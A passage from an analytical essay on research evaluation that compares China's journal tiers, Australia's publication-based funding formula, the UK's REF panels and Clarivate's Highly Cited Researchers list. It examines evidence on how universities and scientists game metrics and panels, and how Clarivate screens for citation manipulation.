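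The last edition, for 2025, shows how much discretion a formula can contain. It gave journals credit for contributing to Chinese research and for their share of high-quality papers by Chinese authors, and many journals based in China moved up a tier. Such criteria can be chosen for honest reasons, since journals that serve Chinese readers can be useful without attracting many foreign citations. But whoever sets them can raise the value of thousands of scientists' papers without any improvement in the papers themselves.

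A state institute soon released a replacement. Its September 2026 list names 6,132 leading journals, 353 of them Chinese, according to *China releases list of world's leading sci-tech journals* (2026) by Xinhua, the state news agency. Xinhua presented the list as a fair standard for evaluating journals, not scientists, but evaluators may end up using it to judge scientists, as they did with the impact factor. In *Sorting Out Journals*, Wang, Halffman and Zhang describe a "remarkable proliferation" of Chinese journal lists, which their makers developed to avoid the dominance of the impact factor. A list avoids the false precision of a score with three decimal places, but a university can still pay or promote people according to a journal's tier.

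So there is good reason to suspect that many institutions kept counting papers informally. Xu also expects them to use "flexible transitional benchmarks" for a while. It is harder to tell whether personal ties have come to matter more since 2020, because the data of Fisman and colleagues end in 2013 and concern the academies, whose elections never depended on a paper count. Their findings do suggest looking for such influence in panels that meet in private, decide by a simple majority and include people with ties to the candidates.

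Zhu and Ye (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose a mixed system meant to avoid the faults of both methods. They point out that in 2010 Ye had already identified both excessive counting and favoritism among reviewers as problems, so replacing one method with the other was unlikely to be enough. Their system assesses the form of a piece of research (such as its length or the number of papers), its content and its usefulness. Experts lead the assessment, and citation data are a check on their conclusions. Usefulness matters most but can take more than five years to show, which is a long time for a young scientist to wait for a promotion.

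Zhu and Ye also want somebody to assess the reviewers' credibility, and they want candidates to be able to appeal. These measures address favoritism more directly than another indicator would. But if a university's leaders choose both the reviewers and the people who assess them, the assessors will have the same personal ties as the reviewers.

Publishing the reviews would let outsiders do some of the checking. The platform MetaROR did this for the proposal itself in September 2026, when it published *Beyond the binary* with two peer reviews and an editorial assessment. Open review is harder for promotions than for articles, because a reviewer who publicly criticizes a colleague's career may have to work in the same department as that colleague for decades, whereas one who criticizes a theory risks an argument with its authors.

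## National research assessments in Australia and the United Kingdom

China's bonuses went to individual authors for particular papers. In the 1990s Australia paid universities according to how much they published, but far less per paper, and researchers still disagree about how this affected Australian science. The United Kingdom has used panels since 1986 to help decide how much research money each university gets, though ministers have considered replacing them with metrics more than once.

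### A price for every paper

In the 1990s the Australian government set aside about 5% of universities' operating grants for research and used a formula to divide this money among them. The formula originally counted only the research income a university won from outside sources. In 1995 the government added research students and publications to the formula.

*What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?* (Butler, 2004) calculates how much funding Australian universities received for each publication. In 1996, the government allocated A$32.1 million by publication count, or A$761 per publication. After auditing a sample of universities' lists, it cut the eligible types of publication from 22 to four, which left fewer publications to share the money. It later distributed much more of its research funding by formula. By 2002, a refereed article earned A$3,307 and a book earned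 five times as much.

An article in *Nature* earned a university the same amount as one in the least-cited refereed journal. Universities had to prove that a journal used referees unless Garfield's institute indexed it, so the easiest way to earn more was to publish in an undemanding indexed journal. *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* (Butler, 2003) reports that many universities passed the money on to the departments, or even the people, who had earned it, so individual scientists often felt the incentive too.

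Butler divided the journals in the Science Citation Index into quarters by how often other papers cited their articles. She then tracked Australian universities' share of the world's papers in each quarter.

| Journals | Change in share, 1981–85 to 1988–92 | Change in share, 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Most cited quarter | −2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
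| Least cited quarter | −4% | +100% |

Output grew everywhere, but most where papers were probably easiest to get accepted. New universities accounted for less than a third of the growth, and staff numbers rose no faster than before. Australian hospitals, government laboratories and the national research organization CSIRO, none of which the formula covered, showed no similar shift. This comparison is the best evidence that the formula mattered, because a general change in Australian science or in the index should have affected these institutions too.

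The incentive affected universities differently. Adelaide's share rose by 206% in the least cited quarter and 23% in the most cited, while James Cook University's grew fastest in the most cited quarter. Researchers also had to impress grant committees and future employers, who didn't necessarily reward the same things as the formula.

How much of this was gaming is debatable. A paper in a little-cited journal may report useful work that would otherwise have gone unpublished, or it may be half of a result split across two papers, and the journal's citation rate can't show which.

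Purnell (2019), in *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings*, found a similar case in Indonesia, where the share of conference papers in research output rose far above the global norm, which happened in no other Southeast Asian country. Guidelines from 2012 and 2014 had encouraged internationally indexed publications without distinguishing journal articles from conference papers, which are often quicker to publish. Later guidelines gave journal articles slightly more weight.

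Australia's formula would have been just as easy to amend, but the universities opposed changing it. In 1999 the government said that counting publications had probably raised their volume "at the expense of quality", and proposed to drop the count. The vice-chancellors argued for keeping it. Publications were supposed to determine 10% of the main research fund, but more than half of the universities, especially smaller ones, received more than 10% of their money that way, and one received over 40%. The government gave in, and publications stayed in the formula until 2017. Central Queensland University, however, complained that collecting and checking its publication lists cost more than they earned.

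### The dispute over Australian quality

Butler's best-known claim is that the quality of Australian research fell. In *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003), Butler reported that the country's share of indexed papers had grown by 25% in a decade, while its rank by citation impact had dropped from sixth among 11 rich countries in 1988 to tenth by 1993. Butler blamed a culture of evaluation that counted papers with little attention to their quality.

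The paper became a standard warning against paying for publications. In *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017) repeated the analysis with more years of data and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that Australia's share of papers and the quality of those papers both rose after the reform. They wrote that if this kind of funding affects quality at all, the effect is "positive and not negative".

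Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Suppose a country publishes 100 papers in each quartile of journals, and the papers average 8, 4, 2 and 1 citations. Its 400 papers receive 1,500 citations, or 3.75 each. If output then grows at the rates in the last column of the table, 598 papers will receive 1,994 citations. The total rises by a third, while the average falls by 11% to 3.33. But if papers in every quartile also drew 13% more citations, the average would end up slightly above where it started. Papers can therefore improve overall despite a shift towards weaker journals, and only citations to the papers themselves can show whether they did.

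Timing is a bigger problem for Butler. Australia had already fallen to tenth place by 1993, two years before publications entered the formula. Butler replied, in Purnell's summary, that universities knew the change was coming and had begun to respond. This is plausible for 1993, when they started submitting publication lists, but much less so for the first years of the decline. Butler also pointed out that Australians had published more in high-impact journals too, though the growth was slower, and objected to treating a paper in a low-impact journal as low-quality research.

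The reanalysis has a similar weakness. It can show that the predicted collapse didn't happen, but it can't show that paying for papers made them better. Australian papers may have improved after 1995 for reasons unrelated to the formula, and a longer run of data gives other causes more time to affect the results.

The journal that published the reanalysis also published a comment by Martin (2017), *When social scientists disagree*. According to *Quantity versus quality in publication activity* (Gareev and Peker, 2023), Martin tried to reconcile the two sides and thought that the critics had somewhat overstated Butler's claims. Gareev and Peker's own data, from Russian regions between 2009 and 2021, are partly consistent with each side. Regions with more papers per researcher tended to have a smaller share of them in the top journals, as Butler would expect, but their papers also tended to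 have more citations relative to their field, as the critics would expect. These findings are only correlations, and they come from a country with different rules.

A better formula might avoid the problem. In the mid-2000s Norway began funding universities partly by publication counts, but gave more credit for publishing in a higher tier of outlets. Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch (2016) compared Norway with Australia in *What happens when national research funding is linked to differentiated publication counts?* According to the summary in *Science of science* (2022), Norway saw neither a drop in impact nor a shift to weaker journals. Van den Besselaar and Sandström (2017) replied in *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* that the comparison's own evidence contradicts its conclusion.

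There is good evidence that Australian researchers changed where they published, and the funding formula is the most likely cause. The claim people usually repeat, that Australian research got worse as a result, is not well supported.

Tiers also make the formula depend on judgment again, as China's journal ranking did. In Denmark, which adopted a system similar to Norway's, expert panels decided every year which journals and publishers belonged in the higher of two levels.

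### Citations for some fields and panels for others

Australia next planned to have panels grade research with the help of citation data. Butler explained in 2008 that the panels would not use the data "in any formulaic way". A new government abandoned the plan and introduced Excellence in Research for Australia (ERA), which rated each field at each university from 1 to 5. Rounds took place in 2010, 2012, 2015 and 2018.

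ERA assessed the natural sciences and engineering mainly by citations, and the humanities and most social sciences by peer review. A committee of experts decided the final rating in both groups. According to Times Higher Education's *Metrics* (2015), no funding depended on the result, so the ratings mattered mainly for a university's reputation and for how its managers chose to use them.

Brawley, a historian and head of planning at the University of Wollongong, compared how many universities had gone up or down in each field between 2015 and 2018, and found that the fields rated by citations had done clearly better than the others. He had prepared another university's submission in history and archaeology, and expected its rating to rise from 4 to 5 because it had more publications, more income and books from more prestigious publishers, but the rating fell to 3.

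Real improvement could explain the gap only if science improved and the humanities did not, or if the humanities improved too and the panels failed to notice. The second is quite possible, because a panel may reserve its best grades for the best work it sees, whereas all universities can rise at once against a citation benchmark. If 40 history departments all improved by the same amount and the panel still gave a 5 to the top eight, no department's grade would change. Brawley suspects something like this, and compares the panels to teachers who mark "to the curve".

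His best evidence is a university in Queensland whose overall history rating fell even though its ratings for the subfields of history had risen in total. Worse research is unlikely to explain the fall, though the overall rating may have covered work outside the rated subfields. His own department's disappointing result is weaker evidence because he led the submission.

Gaming probably contributed to the rise in citation-based ratings. A university could calculate its citation scores in advance and, where the rules allowed, assign papers to the field in which they would score best, whereas it could only guess how peer reviewers would rate its work. The ratings could also have risen without any effort in Australia if databases added many rarely cited papers, which would lower the world average and make every Australian field look better by comparison.

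The ratings alone don't show how much each explanation contributes, because ERA didn't grade the same field in both ways. But given the direction of the gap, university managers who want to report progress will prefer the fields with a fixed benchmark, whether or not those fields are improving faster. Brawley had favored metrics a decade before the 2018 results, although he estimates that Google Scholar records little more than half of the citations he has found to his own work. Those results made him wish that ERA had rated his field by citations too.

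In August 2022 the education minister, Jason Clare, told the Australian Research Council to stop preparing for the 2023 round of ERA, citing universities' concerns about the workload, and asked it to plan a more data-driven approach. The following year, a government review led by Margaret Sheil advised against reviving ERA. It also advised against replacing it with metrics alone, which can be biased or flawed without expert interpretation. The government accepted the advice to end ERA, which left Australia without a national exercise that graded every university's research by field.

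### Britain's panels and The Metric Tide

The British exercise began in 1986, partly to make budget cuts look less arbitrary, and has been called the Research Excellence Framework (REF) since the 2014 round. In that round, panels in 36 fields graded publications from one star, for nationally recognized work, to four stars, for "world-leading" work. These grades made up 65% of a university's result. The rest depended on the research's effects outside academia and on the research environment.

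*Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review* (Traag and Waltman, 2018) estimates that in 2017–18 a four-star publication brought an English university about £10,000 and a three-star one about £2,000. Publications with one or two stars earned nothing. The payments recurred every year until the next exercise. To earn more, a British university had to persuade a panel that its work was excellent, whereas an Australian university could publish anything that met the rules.

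Assessment by panel was also expensive. REF 2014 cost an estimated £246 million, or about £1,300 for each publication submitted, although that total includes the other two parts of the assessment. Panelists' time accounted for only £19 million. Universities spent £212 million preparing their submissions, so replacing the panels would save little unless it also removed most of this preparation.

Gordon Brown, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, tried to switch to metrics in 2006. The plan failed after the funding council for England concluded that citation data were not reliable enough to be the main indicator. In 2014 the universities minister, David Willetts, asked for another review. James Wilsdon, a professor of science and democracy, led the review, which was published in July 2015 as *The Metric Tide*.

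For the review, the funding council's analysts compared 15 indicators with the grades that panels had given to individual publications. Times Higher Education reported that the best indicator overall, a measure of how heavily a journal is cited, had a correlation of only 0.34 with the grades (1 would be perfect agreement). Agreement was better in some fields, such as clinical medicine, chemistry and economics.

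The analysts also found that, among papers with equal metrics, those by early-career researchers were more likely than those by senior colleagues to get four stars in the biological sciences, but less likely in the social sciences. Women were less likely than men to have four-star papers, although sex made no significant difference to the metrics. The panels may have been biased, or they may have noticed differences that the metrics did not capture.

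The review concluded that metrics "should support, not supplant, expert judgement". Apart from the correlations, its reasons were that databases covered the humanities badly and that most measures of online attention were easy to manipulate, which mattered when more than £1 billion a year depended on the results. The review had also heard about tensions between disciplines in Australia's split system, and some of its members feared that using metrics only for the sciences would make the humanities look less worthwhile.

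### Single papers and whole departments

Most earlier comparisons had found correlations of around 0.7 between metrics and British panels' ratings, and some had reached 0.9. Those studies compared departments or universities, while *The Metric Tide* compared single publications, and Traag and Waltman attribute much of the difference in results to this.

Panel scores and citation scores agree better for department averages than for single papers because errors partly cancel in an average. Suppose each score for a paper equals the quality of the department plus an error, the two errors are independent, and the variance of each error is four times the variance in quality between departments. The correlation for single papers is then 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. If each department submits 25 papers and the scores are averaged, the variance of each error falls to 4/25 of the variance in quality, and the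 correlation rises to 1/(1 + 0.16), or 0.86.

For physics departments in REF 2014, Traag and Waltman found a correlation of 0.86 between the percentage of a department's publications that received four stars and the percentage that were among the most cited tenth in their field. The correlation also exceeded 0.8 in clinical medicine, chemistry, economics and public health.

Averaging removes only errors that differ from paper to paper. If citations undervalue a whole type of research, a department that specializes in it will still get a low score, even with 1,000 papers. Oxford's physicists would have had 22% fewer four-star publications under the metric, and Aberystwyth's would have had 255% more.

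Other high correlations mean very little because they compare totals, and large departments have more four-star papers and more highly cited papers regardless of quality. In mathematics, the correlation between the two is 0.96 for totals but only 0.39 for percentages. In a simulation by Traag and Waltman, two unrelated scores reached a correlation of 0.7 to 0.8 after both were multiplied by the size of the institution.

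They therefore prefer to measure how much the results would change if Britain switched to metrics. In physics, the share of a department's publications rated four stars would typically change by almost three percentage points, so a department at 30% would have about an even chance of staying between 27% and 33%. Its number of four-star publications, and therefore roughly its funding, would typically change by 12%. In biology, the typical change in this number is 32%, even though the correlation of the totals is 0.98.

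Traag and Waltman's model suggests that repeating the peer review with a second panel would change the totals by 10–15% in many fields, which is similar to the 12% change from using metrics in physics. Metrics in physics may therefore match a panel about as well as another panel would. However, Traag and Waltman had to assume how inconsistent the panels were, because nobody had graded REF submissions twice.

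The panels may also have agreed with the metrics partly because some panels could consult citation data and others probably knew which papers were famous. In that case, the panels added less independent judgment than one would expect from their cost.

The main limitation of this evidence for comparing formulas with judgment is that funding depended on the panels' grades rather than citation counts. Universities therefore had little reason to inflate citations for the REF's sake. If Britain switched to citation counts, universities would have a reason to inflate them, and the correlation of 0.86 might not last. Traag and Waltman give this as a reason for not recommending a switch even in fields where the two methods agree.

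Agreement at the department level also doesn't justify using citations to choose between individuals. Sajindra and Ó Colgáin (2026), in *Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails*, compared Irish researchers who wrote highly cited papers with those whom panels chose for national and European grants. The test for a highly cited paper was lenient enough to include about a quarter of the papers. Even so, the median winner in some groups of grant winners had written none in the period, and in the other groups the median winner had written fewer than the median researcher on the citation list. Sajindra and Ó Colgáin think panels should look at such data before reading applications. But grant panels judge plans as well as past work, so the mismatch doesn't show which method leads to better choices.

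### Preparing for a panel

A university can't calculate a panel's grades in advance, but it can raise them by choosing which work to submit. In REF 2014, universities decided which researchers to submit, with up to four publications each. Suppose a department has 20 researchers and 80 publications, and its ten best researchers wrote all 24 of the four-star ones. Submitting only those ten instead of all 20 raises the four-star share of its submission from 30% to 60%. If the omitted work would have earned two stars or fewer, the department loses no money by leaving it out and rises in the rankings.

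This selection was legal, but the excluded researchers learned from it what their university thought of them. Sayer, a historian at Lancaster University, wrote in 2014 that some of his colleagues had stopped speaking to one another because of the selection.

Universities could also time their hiring, because a researcher's papers, including those written elsewhere, counted for whichever university employed the researcher on a fixed date. Someone with four four-star papers could bring a new employer roughly £40,000 a year until the next exercise. The hire improved that university's result without adding to the country's research.

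Publication dates may have shifted too. A contributor to Times Higher Education's *In response* cites their own study of REF 2014, which found that about 25% of outputs appeared in the last year before the deadline and about 10% in the first year of the six-year period. An even spread would have put about 17% in each year. Some authors surely hurried to finish, but universities may also have preferred to submit recent work.

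Universities also adapted to what they thought panels liked. Purnell cites a study by Marques and others in which journal articles rose from 57% of submissions in 2001 to 77% in 2014, while other types, such as books and conference papers, declined. The panels had no formula that favored articles. Universities seem to have guessed that articles would score well, so judgment can narrow what researchers produce much as a metric does.

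The statements about effects outside academia are probably the easiest part to polish. A university picks a few success stories, collects evidence for them and can pay a professional to write them up. This part of REF 2014 cost £55 million, by one estimate. A panel can check whether a hospital adopted a treatment, but a particular paper's share of the credit is much harder to check, and good writing can exaggerate it.

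After a review by the economist Nicholas Stern in 2016, the funding bodies changed several rules for REF 2021. Universities had to submit everyone with significant responsibility for research. They had to submit an average of 2.5 publications per full-time post, with between one and five from each person. When a researcher moved, both the old and the new employer could submit work the researcher had published before leaving.

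This made it much harder to hide weak researchers, but a university could still exclude them by moving them to teaching-only contracts. The change on hiring reduced the old employer's loss when a researcher left, but the new employer kept much of its incentive to poach. It also allowed the exercise to credit the same paper to two universities.

None of these tricks involves influencing a panelist, and most would work with any panel. In that respect the REF resembles a formula. Although grades depend on judgment, the rules on who and what counts are published, and universities can all exploit them in the same way.

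### Are the panels expert?

Sayer mainly objects that the REF doesn't deserve to be called peer review. A journal usually sends an article to at least two specialists, who have to explain their opinions. In REF 2014, about 1,000 assessors graded 191,232 publications in under a year, and on some panels, such as history, only one assessor might read a given publication. One physicist calculated that each member of the physics panel had to read 640 papers, about two a day. A panelist in the 2008 exercise said that properly reading the 1,200 articles assigned to him would take two years of full-time work.

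The panels also had gaps in expertise. According to Sayer, nobody on the history panel specialized in China, Japan, the Middle East or Latin America. Almost all panelists worked at British universities, though they had to decide whether research was world-leading.

Sayer also describes conditions that would make capture easy. Learned societies had to endorse applicants for panel chair, the chairs advised on who should join them, and at least a third of the members had to have served before. The National Endowment for the Humanities, an American funder, instead bars its evaluators from serving in consecutive competitions. In 2008 the British panels shredded documents showing how they had reached their grades and told members to destroy their notes, so that nobody could obtain them under freedom of information law. Italy's national qualification, by contrast, published every vote, which later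 allowed economists to measure favoritism.

Sayer gives no example of a panelist who rewarded a friend or punished a rival, but this is weak evidence that it didn't happen, because the records that might have shown it no longer exist. There are still reasons to expect less favoritism than in an Italian local competition. Panelists did not assess their own universities, and one paper has little effect on a large department's result, whereas one vote in an Italian competition can decide who gets a job.

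Sayer would choose suitable metrics over the REF, mainly because they are cheaper and do less harm to morale. He thinks panels measure whether work conforms to what a discipline expects, citations measure whether other academics have noticed it, and neither measures quality. Stephen Curry, a biologist on the *Metric Tide* group, also rejected the idea that peer review is a "gold standard", but he valued the REF because it showed that universities were willing to submit to hard scrutiny.

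### Reform agreements and REF 2029

Curry, Elizabeth Gadd and Wilsdon published a follow-up review, *Harnessing the Metric Tide*, in December 2022. They still opposed a REF based entirely on metrics. The main change was that they widened the scope from using metrics responsibly to making the whole assessment responsible, including its effects on how universities treat their staff. The funding bodies had also commissioned a study of whether AI could predict the panels' grades.

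International agreements have moved in the same direction. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA, 2013) asks institutions not to judge scientists or articles by a journal's impact factor. The Leiden Manifesto (2015) accepts metrics but asks evaluators to use them in support of expert judgment, adjust for differences between fields, let researchers check their own data and revise indicators regularly. The agreement behind the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA, 2022) goes furthest, asking signatories to base assessment primarily on qualitative judgment, centered on peer review and supported by metrics, and to give up inappropriate uses of the impact factor and the h-index.

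These agreements deal mainly with the faults of metrics. A university that follows them will rely more on its panels, so it also needs rules about who appoints the panelists, how long they serve and what records they keep. Relying on judgment, as CoARA prefers, would help little in a department like those in the Italian nepotism cases unless outsiders did the judging.

REF 2029 keeps the panels. Under the weights the funding bodies announced in December 2025, publications and other research outputs count for 55%, engagement and impact for 25%, and strategy, people and research environment for 20%. The bodies had originally proposed 50%, 25% and 25%, and revised these weights after pausing preparations that autumn.

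The new rules also base the number of outputs a university must submit on its average staff numbers over two academic years, 2025–26 and 2026–27, so it no longer benefits from a burst of hiring just before a single date. But they drop the requirement that every researcher contribute at least one output. A department with 20 researchers must still submit about 50 outputs, and it can now leave out its weakest researchers' work without changing their contracts.

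## The market in citations and the Highly Cited Researchers list

A British university could improve its REF result by hiring a productive researcher just before the census date. Improving its standing on the Highly Cited Researchers list could be cheaper, because a university could get credit for a scientist who never moved there. Clarivate, the company behind the journal impact factor, publishes the list every November, and the 2026 edition names 6,802 people.

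The list matters to universities mainly because the Academic Ranking of World Universities, often called the Shanghai ranking, uses it. It has done so for more than two decades, according to Clarivate's *The continuing evolution of the Highly Cited Researchers list*. The number of listed researchers determines 20% of a university's score. The ranking also counts Nobel Prizes, which universities cannot plan on winning.

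### How a scientist gets on the list

Selection starts with "highly cited papers", the top 1% by citations among papers from the same field and year. Clarivate looks at papers from the previous 11 years in 21 fields. Its staff leave out retracted papers and papers with more than 30 authors, according to Clarivate's *2026 Analysis* (2026). To become a candidate, an author needs enough highly cited papers in a field. Those papers' total citations must also pass a threshold, according to *Evolving Benchmarks*, a guide from the University of Hong Kong's library.

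In Clarivate's *Executive Summary Highly Cited Researchers 2021* (2021), the number of places in a field is the square root of the number of authors on its highly cited papers. A field with 10,000 such authors gets 100 places, and one with 40,000 gets 200. A separate cross-field category is for people who have influence across several fields but don't qualify in any one of them. It accounted for 3,251 of the 7,090 awards in 2026 (some people receive more than one).

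Because the top 1% is a relative standard, gaming it directly hurts other people. If a field publishes 5,000 papers in a year, only 50 can be highly cited, so a group that games 20 of its own papers into the top 50 displaces 20 others, however good those are. In contrast, when the chemist adds a citation to reach her university's threshold of 60, nobody else's total changes.

### Paying for an affiliation

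The simplest way for a university to gain listed researchers was to pay them to name it as an affiliation, which required no change to anyone's citations. In 2011 the journalist Yudhijit Bhattacharjee reported in *Science* that King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia was offering highly cited scientists $72,000 a year to add it to their entry on the list as a second affiliation and spend a week or two there each year. More than 60 had signed up.

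A few more awards can noticeably raise a university's rank. In Clarivate's 2026 table of institutions, those with 27 awards share 48th place and those with 31 share 37th, so a university with 27 could climb 11 places by adding four. At the 2011 price, that would cost $288,000 a year, far less than hiring four eminent professors and equipping their laboratories.

The offers continued for years. In 2023 the newspaper El País reported that the University of Córdoba in Spain had suspended a chemist without pay for 13 years because he had presented himself as a researcher at other institutions, including King Saud University. According to Wikipedia's article *Highly Cited Researchers*, the number of listed researchers in Saudi Arabia fell by 30% after Clarivate corrected the affiliations.

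Clarivate now counts only a researcher's home institution as the primary affiliation. *Evaluation and selection* (2025) defines this as typically the place where the researcher lives and does most of their work. A fellowship elsewhere doesn't count when the researcher is clearly based at the home institution. Since 2024, staff have also made extra checks in complicated cases, sometimes by asking the institutions. This problem was relatively easy to fix because an employer can confirm where someone works, while it is much harder to confirm why one mathematician cited another.

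### The removal of mathematics

In 2023 Clarivate dropped mathematics from the list. Michele Catanzaro explained the background in *Science* in January 2024, using counts by the Spanish mathematician Domingo Docampo. From 2008 to 2010, the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), had 28 papers among the most cited 1% in mathematics, and Princeton had 27. From 2021 to 2023, UCLA had one. China Medical University in Taiwan, which has no mathematics department, had 95.

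Mathematics is an easy target because its papers receive few citations and its specialties have little to do with each other. If 25 citations are enough to put a recent paper in the top 1%, about 30 people who cite one another can fill many of those places. The same group would have little effect in a field where a paper needs 200 citations. David Pendlebury, Clarivate's head of research analysis, said that one topic had come to dominate the field, with "all the markings of people gaming", according to Retraction Watch's *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers in Highly Cited Researchers* (2025).

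A topic can also attract many citations without researchers agreeing to cite one another. In a comment under that article, the mathematician Fatiha Alabau-Boussouira pointed to a six-page paper from 2014 that defines a new "fractional derivative". It had 2,831 citations by January 2026, about 150 more than two months earlier. For ordinary differentiable functions, the new derivative is the usual one multiplied by a power of the variable, and Alabau-Boussouira argues that the paper largely restates basic calculus. But anyone who uses the definition has an honest reason to cite it. Citation counts alone therefore can't be used to tell a citation ring from a fashion for an unimportant idea.

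Mathematics returned to the list in 2025 with 65 researchers, and had 60 awards in 2026. Clarivate's analysts now remove suspicious papers before they start counting. In 2025 they also asked Docampo to test the mathematicians they had chosen with his own algorithm, which weights citations by the quality of the citing work. The two methods agreed, which is reassuring about the people on the list. But because the test covered only those people, it couldn't show whether the screening had removed anyone unfairly.

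Some scientists raise their citation counts without a group by citing themselves. In 2019 Richard Van Noorden and Dalmeet Singh Chawla reported in *Nature* on a database of about 100,000 highly cited scientists compiled by John Ioannidis and colleagues. The median scientist received 12.7% of their citations from themselves or their coauthors. At least 250 received more than half that way, and one received 94%. Self-citation is free and needs no accomplice, but it is the easiest kind of padding to detect because the same name appears on both papers.

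### Citations and papers for sale

A citation from a stranger looks much better, and it can be bought. For *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) invented a scientist, gave him a Google Scholar profile and bought him 50 citations from a company for $300. The citations appeared. The team also surveyed faculty at leading universities and found that many use Google Scholar when they evaluate other scientists.

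The one citation that the chemist needs would cost $6. A single undercover purchase shows that real scientists could buy citations, but not how many do. The company could sell the same service to a physicist or a historian.

Paper mills can supply citations too, because every fake paper has a reference list. Clarivate also describes social media markets where researchers buy authorship of other people's papers. Richardson, Hong and colleagues estimated in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly* (PNAS, 2025) that the number of suspected paper-mill articles doubled every 1.5 years, while retractions doubled every 3.3 years and the scientific literature as a whole every 15 years.

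At those rates, suspected fakes quadruple in three years, retractions nearly double, and the total number of papers rises by 15%. The first figure may be too high, because more investigators are looking for fake papers and they have become better at spotting them. But only a very large improvement in detection could explain all of the difference in growth.

Some of the fakes seem to have got through with help from editors, who are supposed to exercise judgment. Richardson and colleagues could look for editors with unusually many retractions at the large journal *PLOS ONE* only because it names the editor who handled each article. They identified 45, who had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30% of those it later retracted. Chance can't explain the whole pattern, though a few of these editors may have been careless or unlucky.

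The demand comes from rewards tied to publication and citation counts, such as the cash that some Chinese universities paid for papers. Many open-access journals also have an incentive to accept more papers, because they charge authors a fee for each one.

### Editors who demand citations

Editors can also raise their journal's score by pressuring authors, whose papers they can reject, to cite it. In *Coercive Citation in Academic Publishing*, Wilhite and Fong (2012) surveyed researchers in economics, sociology, psychology and business, and received more than 6,600 replies. They counted a request as coercive if the editor asked for more citations to the journal without naming any particular work or saying that the manuscript had missed something relevant.

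About one in five respondents said that an editor had done this to them, and together they named 175 journals. The editors tended to target junior researchers, who had more to lose from a rejection. Most respondents thought the practice was wrong, but 57% said they would add superfluous citations without being asked before submitting to a journal with this reputation.

If a small journal has 50 citations to its 50 articles from the previous two years, 25 authors who each add two more will double its impact factor from 1.0 to 2.0. A formula that leaves no room for discretion can therefore still be corrupted by someone with discretion over something else, in this case an editor who decides which papers to publish. Authors pressured to add citations are also poorly placed to complain, because a complaint would identify them to an editor who may judge their next paper.

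The survey relied on what people remembered and chose to report, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. Even so, it found evidence that citation data would probably have missed, because a database can show an unusual number of citations to a journal but not the email that asked for them.

### Screening the candidates

Clarivate now excludes far more candidates from the Highly Cited Researchers list than it did in 2021, when it excluded about 300. Clarivate (2023) reported that exclusions rose from 500 in 2022 to more than 1,000 in 2023. In 2025, it excluded about 2,400 over integrity concerns, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Hyperprolific authors’ omitted from highly cited researcher list* (2025).

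| List | People named | Candidates excluded | Share of candidates excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 6,602 | about 300 | 4.5% |
| 2022 | nearly 7,000 | 500 | about 7% |
| 2023 | 6,849 | more than 1,000 | about 13% |
| 2024 | 6,636 | 2,045 | 23% |
| 2025 | 6,868 | about 2,400 | about 26% |
| 2026 | 6,802 | no total published | |

Clarivate kept adding tests over these four years, so the eightfold rise in the numbers doesn't show that cheating grew eightfold. It applied some of the tests by hand to particular countries or subjects until 2025, when it began applying them to everyone. Clarivate's *Celebrating excellence, elevating integrity standards* describes this as a shift from manual inspection to algorithms, with people still making qualitative evaluations.

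Clarivate's analysts look for scientists who publish an extreme number of papers, such as several a week for years. Clarivate (2025) excluded 432 potential awards on this ground that year, mostly in China, where researchers often add senior colleagues as authors out of respect. If more than half of a scientist's citations come from coauthors, the analysts doubt that the work has influenced the wider field. They also look for people who repeatedly cite each other, and for authors with too many review articles, which summarize other people's research and receive four or five times as many citations as ordinary articles.

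Clarivate takes some of its evidence from outside the citation data. Since 2022 it has checked candidates against a database of retractions maintained by Retraction Watch, according to that organization's *Why misconduct could keep scientists from earning Highly Cited Researcher designations* (2022). In 2023 the company also began considering concerns raised by research institutes, by customers and on websites where scientists criticize papers, including some from anonymous sources. It says it uses such claims when it can verify them.

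The list is no longer strictly a formula metric, because preferring original research to reviews, or international influence to local influence, is a judgment about what good science is. An agronomist whose work matters to farmers in one region might fail the test of international influence without having done anything wrong. The people who set these tests could also favor someone, as panel members could. There is no evidence that they have, but candidates can't check whether they did.

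Excluded scientists can't check the result because Clarivate keeps the cut-offs secret. Clarivate's *Highly Cited Researchers* (2026), its page of frequently asked questions, says that publishing them might encourage gaming. This is a sensible precaution, because scientists don't need to know the limit on padding to know what good work is. They would have to guess if Clarivate kept secret which of two useful tasks it rewarded. But the secrecy also removes one of the main arguments for using a formula, which was that an excluded scientist could recompute the result.

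### Proof and false accusations

Gaming is easier to detect than favoritism, because suspicious citations can be traced to particular papers and authors. Even with Italy's published votes, economists could estimate only the average effect of favoritism and could not identify which committee members were guilty of it.

Unusual citation patterns don't prove that anyone meant to cheat. Ten authors who keep citing each other may be colluding, or they may be the only ten people who work on a problem. The strongest evidence of intent came from outside the databases. Ibrahim and colleagues bought citations, authors told Wilhite and Fong about editors' demands, and scientists showed a journalist the offers they had received. Someone willing to talk can expose favoritism in the same way, so the advantage of public data is mostly that it helps investigators decide whom to ask.

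Clarivate doesn't need to prove misconduct because it accuses no one. When it excludes people for publishing too much, it says it is "not asserting any excluded individual was engaged in misconduct", only that the volume is anomalous. The Times Higher Education headline *Over 1,000 excluded from highly cited researcher list for 'fraud'* (2023) applied the word "fraud" to all the exclusions, though it fits far fewer of the people excluded.

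Mistakes are hard to avoid even with a good test. Suppose that 900 of 9,000 candidates have manipulated their citations, and that a test catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It will flag 720 cheats and 405 honest scientists, so 36% of those flagged will be innocent. A stricter test would catch more cheats but also flag more honest scientists. Nobody has published the real error rates, which would be difficult to estimate without knowing who cheated.

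Clarivate's changes suggest that some earlier exclusions were too harsh. In 2026 it began comparing each candidate's output with what is normal in their field, which let more researchers in clinical medicine onto the list. Some people with similar records had presumably been excluded the year before because doctors publish more papers than geologists. The company doesn't review individual cases on request, although it hears appeals from journals that lose their impact factors.

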